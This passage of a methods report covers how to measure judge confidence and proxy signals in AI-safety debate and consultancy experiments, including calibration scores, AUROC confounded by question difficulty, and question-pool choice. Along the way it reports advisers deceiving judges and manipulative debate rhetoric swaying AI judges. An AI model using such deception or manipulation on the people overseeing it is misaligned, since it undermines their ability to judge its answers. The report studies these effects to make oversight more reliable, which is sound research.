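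The best constant forecast is f = p, which scores p(1 − p), or 0.24 at 60% accuracy, 0.21 at 70%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%. Ratings that score worse lose more through miscalibration than they gain through resolution. The ratings in the example score 0.2075, slightly worse than the constant forecast's 0.2016.

A protocol can therefore lower the Brier score without helping judges tell good verdicts from bad ones. Judges who always report 74% confidence under a protocol where they are right 74% of the time score 0.19, and they score 0.13 under a protocol where both figures are 84%. They are perfectly calibrated under both protocols, but they give every verdict within a protocol the same rating. Researchers who compare protocols should report p(1 − p) beside each Brier score, or report the score's three parts separately.

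### Expected calibration error and its bias

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. It is the sum over bins of (n/N)|s − o|, which is 0.09 in the example. ECE is easier to interpret than the Brier score because it is in units of probability, but it tends to be too high in small samples.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge rates ten verdicts at 80%. On average eight will be correct, but seven or nine is common, and both count as a gap of 10 points. Because ECE ignores the direction of these gaps, they don't cancel, and over many repetitions they average 9.7 points even though the true gap is zero. The average is about 5 points with 40 verdicts and about 1 with 1,000. Using more bins makes the bias worse because each bin holds fewer verdicts. Using very few bins can hide miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence within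 a bin can cancel out.

Michael and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.11 for 154 human debates and 0.17 for 96 human consultancies, using bins of 10 percentage points. If the ratings had been spread evenly over five bins, perfectly calibrated judges would have averaged an ECE of about 0.06 in the debates and 0.07 in the consultancies. Sample size therefore explains little of the difference between the protocols, but both reported figures probably overstate the true miscalibration. Subtracting 0.06 or 0.07 would overcorrect, because the bias shrinks when the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are large.

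A simulation can show how much of an ECE could be noise. Researchers keep the actual ratings, generate each outcome at random with the stated probability, compute the ECE, and repeat this a thousand times. For the 100 invented verdicts, the simulated ECE would average about 0.05, compared with the observed 0.09.

Noise also inflates reliability and resolution. An uninformative score with K distinct values has an expected resolution of about p(1 − p)(K − 1)/N, which is 0.004 in the example. The observed 0.0046 is barely higher, so these 100 verdicts are very weak evidence that confidence is informative. The total Brier score does not have this bias, because it is an average over verdicts and needs no bins.

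### Calibration intercept and slope

Researchers can avoid bins by fitting a logistic regression,

log-odds of being correct = a + b × log-odds of the stated confidence,

where the log-odds of a probability s is log[s/(1 − s)]. Perfect calibration means an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope between 0 and 1 means that the ratings are too extreme, a slope above 1 that they are too timid, and a slope of 0 that they carry no information. Ratings of 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers need to cap them in advance, for example at 99%.

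In the example, the intercept a is 0.50 and the slope b is 0.30. With this intercept, a rating of 50% would correspond to an accuracy of about 62%. To measure average overconfidence, researchers usually fit a second intercept with the slope held at 1. Here it is −0.31, and the negative sign means that judges are overconfident overall.

The 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.09 to 0.70. It excludes 1, so the judges are miscalibrated, but it includes 0, so we cannot tell from these data whether their confidence is informative. This calculation treats the verdicts as independent. If there are several judgments per question, researchers should resample whole questions, as they would for AUROC.

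### Turning agreement and stability into probabilities

Stated confidence is meant as a probability, but agreement and stability are not. A judge whom no other judge agrees with has an agreement score of 0 but may well be right. Researchers therefore have to fit a mapping from raw scores to probabilities before they compute a Brier score or an ECE for agreement or stability.

In the earlier example of three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, the correct mapping takes agreement scores of 0, 1/2 and 1 to accuracies of 30%, 70% and 93%. Unanimous verdicts have a score of 1. When the judges split two to one, the majority's verdicts have a score of 1/2 and the dissenter's has a score of 0.

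For a score with few values, researchers can map each value to the observed share of correct verdicts. For finer scores, they can fit a logistic regression, which estimates only an intercept and a slope, or an isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never decreases but needs more data. Such mappings can also correct overconfident ratings.

Researchers must test the mapping on questions they did not use to fit it. Replacing each rating with the share of correct answers observed at that rating makes reliability exactly zero on the same data, even if the score is worthless. This replacement produced the Brier score of 0.197 in the example. On new questions from the same population, the same mapping would score about 0.209 on average, worse than the original ratings scored on the original questions. The apparent improvement came from fitting noise in three small groups.

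The data must be split by question into a set for fitting the mapping and a set for testing it. If one judgment on a misleading question helps fit the mapping and another helps test it, the test is not independent. A practical method is to divide the questions into five groups, fit the mapping on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each group has been tested once. A laboratory that will use new judges should also use different judges for fitting and testing.

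Each protocol also needs its own mapping. In the invented debates and consultancies, a rating of 90% corresponded to 90% accuracy after a debate but 70% after a consultancy, so a pooled mapping would be wrong for both.

Even a mapping that passes this test can fail on other kinds of questions. If the three judges were each right 60% of the time on those questions instead of 70%, their unanimous verdicts would be right 77% of the time, not 93%. Agreement would still rank verdicts in the correct order, but a laboratory using the old mapping would trust the unanimous ones far too much, and it could not discover the error without an answer key.

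### Confidence before and after debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* measured calibration in people who often held strong views on COVID-19. The researchers selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, and recruited 68 judges in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge ruled a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, they gave a new verdict and rating.

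Each protocol had 448 sessions. The Brier scores and accuracies below cover only these human judges and COVID-19 claims. The study also used 184 climate claims, but only AI judges assessed those, so the scores are not evidence about people's calibration on climate questions.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | p(1 − p) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
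| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

The last column is reliability minus resolution. Debate lowered the Brier score by 0.041. The rise in accuracy accounts for 0.023 of that, and the remaining 0.018 came from better calibration, better resolution or both. Consultancy raised the score by 0.069, and the change in accuracy accounts for only 0.003 of that. The judges' confidence in consultancy became a much worse guide to whether their verdicts were right. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancy and about 10 in debate.

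All four Brier scores are worse than the score that a constant forecast at the true accuracy would have received. The judges were still overconfident after debates, especially above 80%, so their raw ratings would have been poor probability estimates.

The rating scale may be part of the problem, because it began at 0 even though a judge choosing between true and false should never be less than 50% confident in the chosen answer. The rates at which judges changed their answers imply that those with initial ratings of 40 or below were right 57% of the time before debates and 49% before consultancies. These judges seem to have used low ratings to mean that they were guessing, rather than that they were probably wrong. The study's calibration plots nevertheless treat the ratings as probabilities of being correct. Under that treatment, a guess rated 20 has an expected Brier score of 0.34, while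 the same guess rated 50 scores 0.25. A scale from 50 to 100 would prevent judges from rating guesses below 50.

The comparison between protocols also has a weakness, because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then kept 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The initial Brier scores were nearly equal, which suggests that selection and practice had not made the debate judges better calibrated at the start, but those judges may have made better use of what they read.

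In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that human judges of debates about QuALITY stories were underconfident, and that their Brier scores were lower after debates than after consultancies. These judges had practised with a calibration game and could not enter more than 95%, which would both tend to reduce overconfidence. GPT-4-Turbo seems to have been overconfident as a judge, since it was sometimes almost certain of verdicts that it reversed after a swap. The choice of questions also matters, because a pool full of misleading questions can make judges look overconfident.

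### Scoring rules and feedback

Researchers can encourage calibration by rewarding honest probabilities. In the 2023 debates at New York University, Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score of

log₂(q) − 0.05t,

where q is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving out the penalty for length, a judge who reports 50% always scores −1. A judge who believes an answer is 80% likely to be correct can expect −0.72 by reporting 80%, −0.92 by reporting 95% and −1.34 by reporting 99%. Exaggeration is expensive because a confident error costs so much. The Brier score also rewards honesty, but its penalty for a single error never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

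The researchers paid judges by the hour regardless of their score, and relied on a leaderboard to motivate them. The screen showed judges what they would score if each answer were correct. After each debate, judges learned which answer was correct.

Their judges were still overconfident when they gave ratings of 90% or more. In debates between people, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in these debates and overconfident in consultancies with people. The judges in those consultancies were right 74% of the time but scored −1.24 on average, which is worse than if they had reported 50% at the start and stopped. The penalty for length accounted for around 0.2 of that loss. Without it they would have averaged roughly −1.05, while reporting 74% every time would have scored −0.83. Every judge had both the scoring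 rule and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much either one helped.

Evidence from other fields on whether people's calibration can be improved is mixed. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 residents each diagnosed 12 cases, and about half of the residents received feedback. Feedback had no detectable effect on their overall calibration. In an exploratory analysis, it lowered residents' confidence only in their correct diagnoses, where they were already underconfident. Feedback can therefore lower confidence without making it more informative.

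On value questions, nobody can tell judges whether they were right, and no scoring rule can reward them, because q is the probability on the correct answer, which nobody can identify. Researchers could pay judges to predict one another's ratings, but that would reward agreement instead of accuracy. They can still train judges on questions with known answers and then withhold feedback during the test, as Khan and colleagues did. These judges then work under the same conditions as judges of value questions, so any calibration they show at least persists without continual correction.

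## Separating the proxy's signal from question difficulty

A proxy can have a high AUROC simply because its scores are higher on easy questions, even if it is useless for telling which of several verdicts on the same question is right.

Difficulty affects people's confidence, and it affects how stable an AI's answers are, whether or not they are right. Zhou and Jia (2023), in *The Impact of Item Difficulty on Judgment of Confidence*, found that 37 students solving visual puzzles were less confident on harder ones. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by the share of other language models that failed them. Even among problems that a model solved, its repeated answers varied more on harder ones (average rank correlation 0.44).

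*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, a study of people's confidence, reports that in perception experiments, analysing easy and hard trials together makes people seem better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The study found this effect with all the popular measures.

### Two questions with ten answers each

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. On the easy question, nine answers are correct and all ten score 1. On the hard question, one answer is correct and all ten score 0.

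Pairing the ten correct answers with the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs:

| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | ½ | 4½ |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | ½ | 4½ |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.9. Within each question, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score separates the two questions almost perfectly but cannot help choose between two answers to the same question.

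Any pooled AUROC splits in this way. If w is the share of pairs in which both judgments concern the same question, then

pooled AUROC = w × (same-question AUROC) + (1 − w) × (different-question AUROC).

In the example, w is 0.18, but in a real study it is usually tiny. With n equally hard questions and m judges on each, w is about (m − 1)/(nm), which is 0.008 for 100 questions and five judges, and it is even smaller when difficulty varies. The pooled AUROC would therefore hardly change if the same-question AUROC fell from 0.7 to 0.5.

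Earlier research had reported that a language model's internal state, after only the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of its reasoning, predicts whether it will solve a mathematics problem. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) closely reconstructed one such predictor, which had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens. Bulut then compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, using 22 problems with 256 attempts each, and the AUROC was 0.496, about chance. The predictor had mostly been detecting which problem the model was working on.

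Pooling can also mislead researchers choosing between proxies. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that when a test combines sets of unequal difficulty, the pooled AUROC can reverse how two methods rank within each set.

### Certainty in five reasoning models

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of discrimination on the same data. Their proxy, certainty, measures how strongly a model favours its most likely next token over the alternatives, averaged over a whole response. They tested four versions of it on five models. Each model answered 60 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions, 512 times per question.

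The study used within-question AUROC to compare answers to the same question. To compare questions, it used the probability that, of two questions with different accuracies, the one answered correctly more often has the higher average certainty. The version of certainty that did best averaged 0.615 for answers and 0.740 for questions. Two other versions scored only 0.53 for answers. The score for questions was higher in all 60 combinations of model, question set and version, but the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34.

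This comparison favours questions over single responses, because an average over 512 responses is much less noisy than one response's score. A fairer test compares single responses both within and across questions. In that test, a correct response had higher certainty than an incorrect one 58% of the time when both answered the same question, and 80% of the time when they answered different questions. Pairs from different questions made up 99% of the total, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 was close to the figure for those pairs.

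Questions that a model always or never answered correctly account for part of the gap. Dropping them lowered the average for questions from 0.740 to 0.666, and the remaining difference from 0.615 could be due to chance (interval −0.007 to 0.112). These models were answering questions rather than judging debates, so a judge's confidence could behave differently. A debate study that reports only a pooled AUROC would not show whether it does.

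### When difficulty is a nuisance and when it is the signal

Suppose two judges disagree about a value question, and a laboratory wants to know which one to believe. A score that reflects only the question's difficulty cannot help, because the question is equally hard for both judges. The test therefore needs to remove the effect of difficulty.

If the laboratory instead wants to know which questions its judges can handle, it wants to measure difficulty. It could accept the verdicts on questions with high average confidence and send the others to more judges. Removing difficulty from the test would discard the part of the proxy that is useful for this purpose. The same applies to a filter that keeps the most confident verdicts from a large mixture of questions, because keeping the easy questions raises accuracy.

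The distinction has practical consequences for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied repeated attempts at the same tasks, mostly in programming. On one collection of 80,036 attempts, predicting failure from a task's failure rate alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. With a fixed computing budget, using difficulty to choose which tasks to attempt solved more of them than stopping attempts that seemed to be failing. Stopping attempts early helped only when the within-task AUROC was at least 0.84 to 0.93, and the early-warning systems they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. Zhou and colleagues also used difficulty, choosing how many responses to generate for each question based on certainty early in a response. This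 cut computation by 82% and accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points.

If a proxy works by recognizing easy questions, researchers still need to check whether it also recognizes easy value questions, which have no established answer for judges to partly remember. They also need to check whether the proxy improves on predictions made from the question alone. Bulut ran this second kind of check, starting with a baseline that predicted success from the problem's topic, wording and published difficulty level, with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding signals from the early part of the model's reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.85, a gain that could easily be due to chance (interval −0.05 to 0.17). In a debate study, the baseline could include the question's topic and the judge's confidence before the debate.

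### Comparing judges of the same question

The most direct way to remove difficulty is to compare only judgments on the same question, under the same protocol. If question i has c correct and d incorrect judgments, and its own AUROC is A, then

within-question AUROC = (sum over questions of c × d × A) / (sum over questions of c × d).

This gives every pair equal weight, so with five judges, a question that splits them three to two counts for six pairs and one that splits them four to one counts for four. Researchers can instead average A equally over questions. On the same data, Zhou and colleagues' figure is 0.583 with pairs weighted equally and 0.615 with questions weighted equally. Because the weighting can change the result, researchers should choose it before they see the results.

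We can do this calculation on the invented table of twelve judgments if we ignore its two protocols. The judges were all right on Q1 and all wrong on Q3, so neither question has a pair of one correct and one incorrect judge. On Q2, both correct judges were more confident than the incorrect one. On Q4, both correct judges were less confident than Ines, who was wrong. Confidence ranks two of the four pairs correctly, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5, compared with a pooled AUROC of 0.61.

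When the proxy is agreement and there are two possible answers, every judge in the majority has a higher agreement score than every judge in the minority. A is therefore 1 if the majority is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the average within-question AUROC is the share of split questions on which the majority is right.

#### How many questions contribute

Only questions with mixed verdicts, meaning at least one correct and one incorrect judgment, contribute to a within-question test. If each of m independent judges is right with probability q, the probability of mixed verdicts is

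1 − qᵐ − (1 − q)ᵐ.

Judges of human debates were right 84% of the time in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. At that accuracy, five judges would give mixed verdicts on 58% of questions if all questions were equally hard. If some questions are harder than others and average accuracy stays the same, this share is always lower. The last column below assumes that judges are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, which also averages 84%.

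| Judges per question | Mixed verdicts, equal difficulty | Mixed verdicts, unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 17% |
| 3 | 40% | 26% |
| 5 | 58% | 36% |
| 10 | 83% | 52% |

In the agent data from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, 22% to 41% of model-task combinations had mixed outcomes, which looks more like the last column. Judges who read the same transcript may also adopt the same errors from it, which would further reduce the share with mixed outcomes.

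To see how much a within-question AUROC could vary by chance, researchers can shuffle the correct and incorrect marks among the judges of each question and recompute it many times. If no scores tie, the standard deviation of the shuffled values is

√[sum of c × d × (c + d + 1)/12] / (sum of c × d).

With 100 questions and five judges per question, the standard deviation of the AUROC for an uninformative proxy is about 0.043 if the questions are equally difficult and 0.054 if their difficulty varies as in the table. An observed AUROC of 0.60 would be 2.3 standard deviations above chance in the first case but only 1.9 in the second, although both have 500 judgments.

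Dropping unanimous questions also limits what the result covers. Questions that all five judges get confidently wrong don't affect the within-question AUROC, but those may be the errors a laboratory most needs to catch.

### Two regression models

#### Logistic regression conditional on the question

Within-question AUROC counts which judge was more confident but ignores by how much. A regression can use the size of the difference and test several proxies at once. Let S be the score of judge j on question i, and let C be 1 if the judgment is correct. The model is

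log-odds(C = 1) = αᵢ + βS.

The intercept αᵢ absorbs everything that judges of question i have in common, including the question's difficulty. The coefficient β measures how a judge's odds of being correct change with the score among judges of the same question.

Estimating a separate intercept for every question exaggerates β when each question has few judges. With two judges per question, the estimate tends towards twice the true value. *Conditional logistic regression* avoids this by taking the number of correct judgments on each question as given. If k judges were right, the question contributes the probability that they were these particular k judges:

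exp(β × total score of the k correct judges) / sum of exp(β × total score of the group), over all possible groups of k judges.

The intercepts cancel out. So do unanimous questions, for which only one group is possible.

Suppose β is 0.03 per percentage point of confidence. If two judges disagree, one with 90% confidence and the other with 70%, the odds that the more confident one is right are exp(0.03 × 20), or 1.8 to 1, which is a probability of 65%. If β is zero, choosing the more confident judge is no better than choosing at random.

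#### A mixed model with a question mean and a deviation

Conditional logistic regression cannot show whether the proxy identifies easy questions, because it removes all differences between questions. A mixed model can estimate both relationships. It splits each score into the average score M for the question and the judge's deviation from that average:

log-odds(C = 1) = a + b₁M + b₂(S − M) + uᵢ + vⱼ.

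Here a is the overall intercept. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ let some questions be harder and some judges more accurate than the scores predict. The model treats both terms as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero.

- b₁ compares questions. It is the change in log-odds when a question's average score is one unit higher.
- b₂ compares judges of the same question. It is the change in log-odds when one judge's score is one unit further above the question's average, and it plays the same role as β.

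For example, let b₁ be 0.06 and b₂ be 0.02 per percentage point. If average confidence is 10 points higher on one question than on another, the odds of a correct verdict are 1.8 times as high. If one judge is 10 points more confident than another about the same question, the more confident judge's odds are only 1.2 times as high. This proxy would be much better for choosing questions than for choosing verdicts.

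If the researchers had entered only the raw score S, they would have got a single coefficient between b₁ and b₂ and could not have answered either question. Even with the split, noise pulls the estimate of b₁ towards b₂ when each question has few judges, because the average of five ratings depends partly on which five people saw the question.

### Comparing questions of similar difficulty

Some studies have only one judgment per question, which rules out comparisons within questions. Researchers can then compute a *stratified* AUROC by sorting questions into groups of similar difficulty, computing the AUROC in each group, and averaging the results, with each group weighted by its number of pairs of one correct and one incorrect judgment.

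Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, used it to test XConf, a method that bases a language model's confidence on its past performance. XConf finds similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how often the model succeeded. The model then reads those records and states a new confidence, which XConf averages with the success rate. XConf needs graded past answers, so it is not label-free. The researchers compared it with the confidence the model first stated, which is label-free because it needs no graded answers.

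One study tested four models on nine benchmarks. For each model, it sorted questions into four difficulty groups by how many of the other three models solved them, from none to all three.

| | AUROC on all answers | AUROC with difficulty held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| XConf | 0.84 | 0.79 |

XConf stayed above 0.5 in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Holding difficulty constant lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.75 on olympiad problems but did not lower it on a broad test of knowledge.

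Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method does more than predict question difficulty. Their result shows that it adds information to what three other models' results reveal about a question. But three models measure difficulty so coarsely that a pure difficulty predictor could also pass the test. Suppose the probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and a score equals that probability exactly. The score is the same for every answer to a question, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5, but its pooled AUROC is 0.83. After stratifying by the results of three independent solvers with the same probability of success, the AUROC would still be 0.75, because questions in the same group still differ a lot in difficulty. Even with 20 solvers, it would be about 0.64.

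That remaining 0.64 is larger than the whole effect expected from a modest proxy. The researchers also say that XConf captures how hard a question is for one particular model, which a panel of other models cannot measure. The benchmark results are therefore good evidence that confidence reflects more than how hard a question is for other models, but they don't show that confidence can be used to pick the correct answer from several answers to one question.

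### Ways to measure difficulty

Stratifying by difficulty, or controlling for it in a regression, requires measuring it. A question's difficulty is how likely judges from a stated population are to get it wrong under a stated protocol, so the best measure comes from a separate panel of judges from the same population, using the same protocol. The test itself should not include any of the panel's verdicts.

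Panels are expensive, and small ones are noisy. If m judges assess a question and each is right with probability q, the standard error of the question's observed accuracy is

√[q(1 − q)/m].

With five judges, the standard error of a question's observed accuracy is 22 percentage points when q is 50% and 16 points when q is 84%. Suppose true accuracy averages 84% and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. Half of the variance in observed accuracy would then be noise, and adjusting for observed accuracy would leave much of the confounding. With 20 judges per question, noise would account for a fifth of the variance, but a panel for 100 questions would need 2,000 judgments. If researchers can collect that many, it is usually better to add them to the test and compare judges of the same question.

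A panel of AI judges is cheaper than a panel of people, but a question that is hard for AI judges may not be hard for people. Bao and colleagues compared the error rates of eight language models with difficulty ratings based on people's performance, and found rank correlations of 0.35 on one set of 500 mathematics problems and 0.54 on another.

Another option is *accuracy without debate*, which measures a question's difficulty by how often judges get it wrong when they see only the question. This works only if the judges know something about the subject. On the hidden stories that Khan and colleagues used, AI judges without a debate could only guess, so their errors mostly reflected luck. On claims about COVID-19, people were right a little over 60% of the time before any discussion, so their errors are more informative. Still, a debate can make a question easier, or harder if it includes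 a persuasive falsehood. Accuracy without debate is therefore better suited to the baseline check, which shows whether the proxy adds anything to what was known beforehand, than to a full adjustment for difficulty.

*Leave-one-out accuracy* is, for each judgment, the share of the question's other judges who were right. It needs no extra judgments, and it appears safe because it omits only the judgment under test. It is also highly informative across questions. Bulut found that it predicted with an AUROC of 0.873 whether each of 192,315 answers by a reasoning model was correct, even though for 92% of the problems it was computed from a single other answer.

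Within a question, however, leave-one-out accuracy is misleading because of how it is calculated. If four of five judges are right, three of each correct judge's four colleagues are right, while all four of the incorrect judge's colleagues are. The incorrect judgment always gets the higher value, so the within-question AUROC is exactly 0. Adding leave-one-out accuracy to a conditional logistic regression would make the model break down, because leave-one-out accuracy perfectly separates correct from incorrect judgments within each question. Stratifying by it would put judges of the same question into different difficulty groups. Researchers who want to use their existing judges should instead split them at random, measure difficulty with one half and test the proxy on the other.

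### Judge skill, prior beliefs and the adviser's side

Judge skill, like question difficulty, can affect both proxy scores and verdicts, since skilled judges may be both more confident and more accurate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right on all 36 human debates they judged between them, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), differences in ability alone were enough to predict which AI systems would succeed at which tasks with an AUROC of 0.715, even when every task was treated as equally hard.

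Comparing judges of the same question does not control for differences in their skill. To test whether confidence separates each judge's good verdicts from their bad ones, a laboratory can add each judge's average confidence score to the mixed model, as it did with each question's average.

A judge's prior beliefs can even reverse the relationship between confidence and correctness. Carro and colleagues induced accurate beliefs in some judges and mistaken ones in others before a debate. Confidence predicted correctness among judges with accurate beliefs (AUROC 0.83 to 0.89), but judges with mistaken beliefs tended to be more confident when they were wrong (0.10 to 0.37). In an analysis that included both factors, matching the induced belief was associated with 10 points more confidence in an answer, and being correct with only 3.5 points more. Confidence mainly reflected what the judge had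 believed before the debate, so it will look like a good proxy on questions where most judges start out right. Researchers should record each judge's answer before the debate and report the AUROC separately for those who started out right and those who started out wrong.

In consultancy, the adviser's assigned side matters too. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. If judges also find honest advisers more convincing, their confidence will predict correctness partly because it reflects which side the adviser had. Researchers can assign sides at random and report the results for each side separately. They cannot separate the results this way on value questions, because they will not know which side is correct.

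## Choosing the question pool

A proxy can have an AUROC well above 0.5 on one set of questions and well below 0.5 on another, even with the same judges. The result therefore depends partly on how researchers choose the question pool, the set of questions with known answers on which they test the proxy.

### Five requirements that conflict

A good pool meets five requirements:

- The answers are secure, so researchers can trust the marks.
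- Judges do not already know the answers. Otherwise the test measures memory.
- Judges make enough errors, since the rarer outcome limits the precision of AUROC.
- The questions vary in difficulty about as much as the ones the laboratory cares about.
- The questions resemble those on which the laboratory will use the proxy.

No pool does well on all five. The most secure answers are in reference books, where judges may already have seen them. Researchers can avoid this by asking about an unfamiliar story, but judges then have no prior opinions on the subject, whereas most people have opinions on value questions. Harder questions produce more judge errors, but the answer key is also more likely to be wrong. Choosing questions that mislead people produces errors quickly, but it can reverse the relationship between the proxies and judge accuracy. The factual questions most like value questions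 are the ones experts still dispute, and these have no secure answers.

### How a narrow range of scores shrinks a correlation

Suppose judges use confidence ratings of 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95 equally often, and are right 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of the time at those ratings, respectively. A pool of moderately hard questions might produce only the three middle ratings, while a mix of very easy and very hard questions might produce only the lowest and highest.

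| Ratings that occur | Correlation with correctness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 65, 75, 85 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 55, 95 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

In every row, accuracy is five points higher for each ten-point increase in confidence. The rows differ only in the spread of the ratings, yet detecting the correlation in the second row would take about three times as many judgments as detecting the one in the first.

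Researchers can check for this problem even on value questions, because proxy scores need no answer key. Let u be the standard deviation of the scores on the value questions divided by their standard deviation in the pool. If r is the correlation in the pool, the usual correction for a restricted range is

corrected r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

With the three middle ratings, r is 0.09. If the value questions produced all five ratings, u would be 1.73 and the corrected correlation would be 0.15. The formula assumes the relationship stays linear at ratings that never occurred in the pool, so it is safer to choose questions whose ratings spread at least as widely as those of the value questions.

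### How wrong answer keys pull AUROC towards 0.5

Suppose the key is wrong on a random 5% of two-answer questions, so every verdict on those questions gets the opposite mark. If judges are really right 80% of the time, then out of 1,000 judgments researchers will mark 770 as correct, including 10 that are wrong. They will mark 230 as incorrect, including 40 that are right. Let g be the share of "correct" judgments that really are correct (here 0.99), and h the share of "incorrect" judgments that really are correct (0.17). Then

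observed AUROC − 0.5 = (g − h) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

A true AUROC of 0.60 would appear as 0.58. The loss grows as judges become more accurate, because the wrongly marked judgments then make up more of the small "incorrect" group:

| True judge accuracy | 2% of keys wrong | 5% of keys wrong | 10% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

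Wrong answer keys affect within-question AUROC less. A wrong key changes a question's AUROC from A to 1 − A, so an error rate of e multiplies the average distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2e, regardless of accuracy. If 5% of keys are wrong, an average AUROC of 0.60 becomes 0.59.

These figures assume that errors in the answer key are unrelated to the proxy, but they are often related. If the key is out of date and well-informed judges know better, their confident, correct verdicts are scored as errors, which lowers the proxy's measured performance more than random key errors would. If the key's author and the judges share a popular misconception, the judges' confident errors are scored as correct, and the proxy looks better than it is.

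Experts should check the answer key for every question, or for a random sample, without seeing the verdicts or the proxy scores. Rechecking only the questions that judges were marked wrong on overstates the judges' accuracy, because it corrects answer-key errors that counted against them but misses those that counted in their favour.

### Three pools from debate experiments

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY-HARD, the harder subset of QuALITY. A question qualified for this subset if most of five readers got it wrong after 45 seconds with the story and every reader with unlimited time got it right. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that the untimed readers said needed more than a sentence or two of context. Each question had four possible answers. For the debates, the researchers paired the correct answer with the wrong one that the untimed readers had most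 often called the best distractor.

This gives reliable answers that judges do not know. Before 91% of the debates, judges put the chance of each answer between 45% and 55%. The filter mainly removes questions that people can answer by skimming. It does not necessarily select misleading ones, because five readers guessing at random among four answers would fail the filter's test about 90% of the time. Removing easy questions still narrows the range of difficulty, which tends to lower a pooled AUROC, and attractive wrong answers may add confident errors. Requiring careful readers to agree unanimously also excludes ambiguous questions, which questions about values often resemble. A relationship measured on judges with no prior opinion may not hold for judges who already have an opinion.

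**Claims on which beliefs are balanced.** Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims by hand, ten on each of ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each topic has a true and a false general stance, and the specific claims follow from them. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to accept that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, and to reject the true claim that it restricted an existing market. They arranged for about half the judges to start with the true stance and half with the false one.

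Balancing the pool so that about half the judges start out wrong stops a protocol from looking good merely because its judges were already right. But the balance also largely determines the AUROC of confidence, because confidence predicted accuracy well only among judges who started with accurate beliefs. An overall AUROC from this pool therefore applies only where a similar share of judges start out wrong, and nobody knows that share for value questions.

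**Detective stories with tested rhetoric.** *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) used four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. The researchers generated one plain debate per story and 64 versions in which one side used a manipulative style, such as heavy jargon or fallacious reasoning. Six language models judged each version. The researchers kept a version only if at least one model moved towards the manipulative side, compared with its verdict on the plain debate, and none moved away. They regenerated versions that failed this test.

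That filter suited a study of whether rhetoric can sway people, but it would distort a test of agreement among AI judges. It removed debates that pushed the models in opposite directions, so the models probably agree more than usual on those that remain. The manipulation supported the innocent suspect's accuser as often as the culprit's, so the extra agreement would be on wrong answers about as often as right ones, weakening the link between agreement and accuracy. The link between confidence and accuracy would also weaken if the rhetoric made people surer as well as changing their minds.

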